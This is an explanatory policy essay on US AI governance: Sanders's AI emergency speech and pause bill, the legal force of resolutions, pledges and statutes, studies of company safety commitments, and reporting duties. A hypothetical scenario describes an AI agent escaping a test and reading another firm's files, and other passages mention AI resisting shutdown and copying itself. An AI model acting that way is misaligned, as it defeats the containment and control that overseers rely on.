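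An international agreement would need inspections, and Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Large data centres are easy to find, but it is harder to tell what they are being used for. A cluster just large enough to fall under the reporting rule in Biden's 2023 order could in theory reach the bill's threshold in about 28 hours. For data centres both at home and abroad, inspectors would need records from inside the facility or monitoring built into the chips.

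Even some safety advocates think the bill goes too far. The Alliance for Secure AI supports Lieu's kill switch, but it has not endorsed the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised Sanders and Casar but asked for "a more measured approach". A pause of fixed length, with a compute threshold and a list of rules to write before it ended, would answer most of the objections about vagueness and cost.

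### Making society harder to hurt

Governments could instead assume that dangerous AI systems will exist somewhere and prepare for them, an approach often called societal resilience. They could screen DNA orders, improve vaccines, help hospitals and utilities repair their software, and make sure that essential services can run without AI. This approach doesn't require a definition of superintelligence, and it protects people against foreign models, stolen weights and open models that no American shutdown order can reach. Most of these measures would be useful even if the worst predictions about AI are wrong.

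However, defences improve slowly. A hospital may take years to replace old computers, while a new model can find their flaws within days of its release. Governments also tend to neglect preparation between emergencies. Even the new DNA screening policy depends on funding it may not receive.

Resilience works best against biological misuse and ordinary cyberattacks, where faster detection and better vaccines or software can limit the damage. It would help much less against an AI system that could adapt to each new defence and stop people from shutting it down. People who think such a system is decades away can reasonably put resilience first. Those who expect one within a few years will want a pause as well, partly because hospitals and software companies could use the time to prepare.

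## How does a non-binding statement differ in effect from a law?

On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that "AI is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action". The speech changed no law, and no vote followed it. Gioino (2026) notes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can formally declare a national emergency, which unlocks emergency powers. Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence remained in the Senate Commerce Committee, where it had been since September.

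Sanders began the line with "in my view", so he was giving an opinion rather than claiming a power. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that he admitted he is no expert, but said he was "increasingly terrified" and would "rather be safe than sorry". He suggested that November's outages in banking, air travel and email might be the start of "catastrophic breakdowns". The outages are weak evidence for this, since the administration says they were not major coordinated cyberattacks.

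Sanders also compared AI to a restaurant that makes its customers sick, which he said any state would shut down. A health inspector can close a restaurant because a law gives her that power, which a speech could not do. Sanders was asking Congress to pass a similar law for AI.

### What the speech could lead to

Speeches like this can make a politician or an issue better known without changing the outcome. In December 2010, Sanders spoke for more than eight and a half hours against a deal to extend tax cuts. The speech made him a national figure, but the deal became law a week later. He had also given Senate speeches on AI in February and June 2026, and no AI safety law followed either.

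Sanders will have more influence in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers and he plans to reintroduce his bill. Gioino expects him to chair the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions, which would let him hold hearings on AI and jobs, or on preparing for a biological attack. But if his bill goes to the Commerce Committee again, he will need that committee's chair to take it up. In *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, Curi (2026) also sees a longer-term aim of making human survival an issue in the 2028 presidential election. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, has backed similar proposals.

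The change of majority matters more than the speech. On August 10, a group of House members wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson asking for immediate open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Johnson was free to ignore the letter. From January, Democratic committee chairs can schedule such hearings themselves and subpoena executives who refuse to come. Anyone who defies a subpoena risks prosecution for contempt of Congress, although the Justice Department decides whether to bring the case.

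### Resolutions and "sense of Congress" clauses

Even a vote of the whole Senate may have no more legal force than Sanders's speech. *Bills and Resolutions* (Beth, 2004) explains that only bills and joint resolutions can become law. A simple resolution needs the approval of one chamber and a concurrent resolution needs both, but neither goes to the president. Congress often uses them to state an opinion, known as the "sense" of the House, the Senate or Congress.

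The U.S. House of Representatives adopted *H. Res. 1250*, a simple resolution, on December 8, 2020. It set out principles for a national AI strategy but did not require anyone to write the strategy or take any other action. Less than four weeks later, Congress enacted the annual defence bill over President Trump's veto. One part of that law, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, dealt with much the same subject and created a White House office to coordinate federal work on AI.

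Most of these resolutions never get a vote. In November 2025, Senators Chris Coons and Tom Cotton introduced one affirming the importance of American dominance in AI (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance*, 2025). By June 2026, it had not moved past committee.

Scott and Marshall's *S. Con. Res. 30* (2026), a concurrent resolution from March, had also got no further by June. It would endorse the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which large technology companies promised to pay for the electricity and grid equipment their data centres need. According to Senator Rick Scott's office, this would keep the costs from falling on people living nearby. But both the pledge and the resolution are non-binding, so even if Congress adopted the resolution, a family whose electricity bill rose anyway would have no new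 right to sue.

The U.S. Senate's *S.J. Res. 112* (2026) is a current example of a joint resolution, though it concerns export controls in general. The Commerce Department had extended its controls to affiliates of companies on its restricted lists, then suspended that extension for a year. The resolution would cancel the suspension, whether or not the department agreed. But it would probably need enough votes to override a veto, since presidents rarely sign resolutions that cancel their own administration's rules. Lawfare describes a similar struggle between Congress and the president over exports of AI chips.

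A "sense of Congress" clause inside a bill that becomes law is the most confusing case. The president signs it along with everything else, but it still only expresses an opinion and has "no force of law", according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Sense of" Resolutions and Provisions* (2016). Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 contains one about AI and nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes it as stating a national policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle that a human must act to carry out a president's decision to use the weapons. But the same article describes the section as "directing" that the weapons "must" stay under human control, and the summary in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* says it "requires" this. Since even people who read legislation for a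 living can describe a non-binding clause as a requirement, the public is likely to make the same mistake.

In June 2026, Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, proposed a clause on loss of control. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026) would have Congress state that the government should work with frontier companies on research into controlling AI systems' ability to preserve and copy themselves. The clause names no agency and provides no money. To make the research a duty, Congress would have to say which agency "shall" do it, by when and with what funds.

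Non-binding clauses can still have some influence. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal agencies watch them as an early sign that Congress may change the law if an agency doesn't respond. Foreign governments also read them for shifts in American policy. An agency has less reason to worry about a clause if Congress seems unlikely to follow it with legislation.

### What companies promised, and whether they did it

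Companies have made two main sets of promises to governments about advanced AI. The first consists of eight commitments that the White House obtained from fifteen companies in 2023 and from Apple in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased weights, and share information with governments and one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. These promises survived Trump's revocation of Biden's order on AI because they did not depend on it.

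Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. For each of the 16 companies, they searched for evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 scoring zero.

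A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Companies had not agreed to publish evidence on most of the commitments, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures private. Some signatories hardly develop models of their own. The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything, since a company may have been doing the same work already. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making commitments, explaining what they did about each one. Without such a report, outsiders cannot tell whether a company broke a promise or kept it without documenting it.

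The second set dates from the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Twenty companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risk below that level. They also promised to publish safety frameworks, which is much easier to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had not published one, including MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.ai, the three Chinese companies that signed.

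A company can publish a safety framework without making specific commitments. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria for identifying, measuring, reducing and managing risk. The frameworks scored low, and their promises were often too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

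The latest study, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), traced 710 commitments in companies' frameworks across 12 revisions to see what happened to them. Suppose that in one version a company promises outside testing before every release, and in the next it promises this only "where appropriate". That is a material change. If the company announces only that it has updated its approach to outside testing, readers won't learn that the promise got weaker.

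Companies did not clearly disclose 64% of material changes, and their announcements or change lists gave no indication of 30%. About 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. Companies did not clearly disclose 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

The 75% figure is probably somewhat too high, because Zhu counted a change as a weakening even if it also made the commitment stronger in another way. An AI system built on Claude, which is made by one of the companies in the study, did the first round of coding. Zhu reviewed about a third of the results individually, but no second person coded them independently. A company may also have a good reason to drop a promise, such as when a test no longer measures anything useful. The finding about disclosure is harder to excuse, because a company with a good reason could state it.

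In an August letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Senator Sanders (2026) quoted each company's statement that it would pause or stop development under certain conditions, and told them, "That moment is here." Such a letter can embarrass a company but can't force it to keep its promises, and the companies themselves decide when the conditions apply. Meta's promise, for example, applies if a model "is assessed to have reached" a critical threshold, and Meta does the assessing. The Anthropic promise that Sanders quoted dates from 2023, and Zhu counts nine versions of that company's framework.

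### Declarations and open letters

Governments also make non-binding promises to one another. The declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025 are political statements, not treaties, and no court can enforce them. China signed at Bletchley, declined at Seoul and signed again in Paris, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris. None of these decisions changed developers' legal duties.

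The summits had more effect through the work they started than through their declarations alone. The Seoul declaration called for a larger network of government AI safety institutes, and the summit also produced commitments from AI companies and an early version of the *International AI Safety Report*. The institutes can test models, and the report gives governments a shared account of the evidence. Both can be useful even to a country that rejects the next declaration.

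Employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, signed the July letter "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to slow frontier development deliberately, according to The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders Demands Companies Pause AI Development in the Interest of Humanity*. The signatories warned that development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The letter did not bind their employers or commit the signatories to stop working on the models.

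Politicians have since used the letter to support proposals that go further than it does. In his August letter, Sanders described it as a call for a "pause button" and then asked for a pause. In his December speech, he cited the signatories again while arguing for a ban. Someone can want the industry to be able to pause without wanting it to pause now, and some signatories may well oppose Sanders's bill. The letter is good evidence that many people inside the companies think the industry may need to slow down and lacks the means to do it safely.

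### How a promise becomes enforceable

A public promise usually isn't a contract, because the public gives nothing in return. But a company can still face legal consequences for breaking its promise.

A company's non-binding statement can have legal consequences under laws against deception. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, and states have similar laws. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI also alleges that the company misled the public about safety.

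Deception law is most effective against a clear statement of fact, such as "outside experts tested this model before release". It is much less effective against a promise to test "as appropriate", and a company that makes a promise and later changes its mind may not have deceived anyone. A court might also doubt that a promise about human extinction influenced a customer's decision to subscribe to a chatbot. Companies can avoid most of the legal risk by promising less, so the law gives them an unfortunate incentive to do so.

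Governments can also write a promise into a contract. A federal agency could buy a model on condition that the developer report any loss of control within three days, and could cancel the purchase or claim damages if the developer failed to report. A false claim for payment could amount to fraud against the government. But normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and a developer that doesn't want the sale can refuse the condition.

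Unlike a non-binding statement, a law can require a company to follow its own published promises. California's SB 53 does this with safety frameworks that had been voluntary. It adopts the procedure from the Seoul commitments but omits their strongest promise, that a developer will stop if it can't make a model safe. Europe's Code of Practice comes closer to that promise because it includes go/no-go decisions.

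The law can also influence the companies in turn. Zhu found that a compliance document from Anthropic repeats SB 53's language on revisions almost word for word. The document lists the changes across four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier ones, so readers can't check the list against them.

Bills sometimes borrow from statements too. The U.S. Senate bill to halt data centre construction opens with findings that cite warnings from experts and industry leaders. Findings explain why Congress is acting and may help a court interpret the law, but the legal duties come from the clauses that follow.

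### One duty, five instruments

A government that wants to know whenever a developer loses control of a model could use any of five instruments, with very different results.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | Penalty | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A speech calling for reports | Nobody | Nobody | None | There is nothing to undo |
| A pledge, such as the 2023 promise to share information with governments | Nobody in law; signatories gave their word | Nobody directly, though regulators could pursue deception | Bad publicity, or whatever deception law allows | The company |
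| An executive order under section 705 of the Defense Production Act | Developers that the order names | Federal prosecutors | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison for wilful refusal | This president or the next, or a court |
| A pending bill, the July FRONTIER Act | Nobody yet; developers above the compute threshold if it passes | The Commerce Department, if it passes | Up to $1 million a day, if it passes | It lapses on January 3, 2027 unless it becomes law first |
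| A statute, SB 53 | Frontier developers | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | California's legislature, Congress or a court |

The executive order in this table is hypothetical. It would add incidents to the information that Biden's 2023 order demanded.

Suppose that in March 2027 an AI agent at a large developer escapes from a test, spends two days reading another company's files and hurts nobody. The speech would have no effect. The pledge might lead the developer to contact officials in Washington, because the incident reveals a dangerous capability, but the developer could choose not to. A new executive order could require a report if the president had signed it and its wording was broad enough. The FRONTIER Act could also require one if a later Congress had passed the same text and its reporting rules were in force. SB 53 would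 be in force but probably wouldn't require a report, because its duty to report loss of control applies only when someone is killed or injured.

The pledge covers more incidents than the statute because companies will sign a broad promise that nobody can enforce. Once lawmakers attach a fine, the companies' lobbyists and lawyers have reason to contest the wording, and the result can be an enforceable duty that covers few of the events people had in mind.

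### When a law changes little

A law can also fail because it lets companies decide whether it applies to them. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish yearly bias audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that students looked for these audits at 391 employers and found 18. Because the law gave employers wide discretion over whether their software counted, an outsider could not tell which of the other employers were breaking it.

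Some of the AI laws have similar weaknesses. Under SB 53, a developer has to justify only a "material modification" to its safety framework. Zhu points out that the law doesn't define the term, so the developer can decide that a change is too small to mention. Even when it publishes a justification, it doesn't have to list what changed, and Europe's Code doesn't require this either. The European and South Korean laws could also have little effect because Europe's AI Office is thinly staffed and South Korea's fines are very low.

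Anthropic has voluntarily published a copy of every revision to its main safety policy since version 2.2 with each deletion and addition marked, which neither California nor the EU requires. But the companies that volunteer are the ones that least need a rule, so this doesn't show that pledges work as well as laws. Zhu wants the law to make developers list every change to a commitment. That would add very little work for Anthropic but make much more difference at xAI, which has revised its framework four times and, according to Zhu, published no account of the changes.
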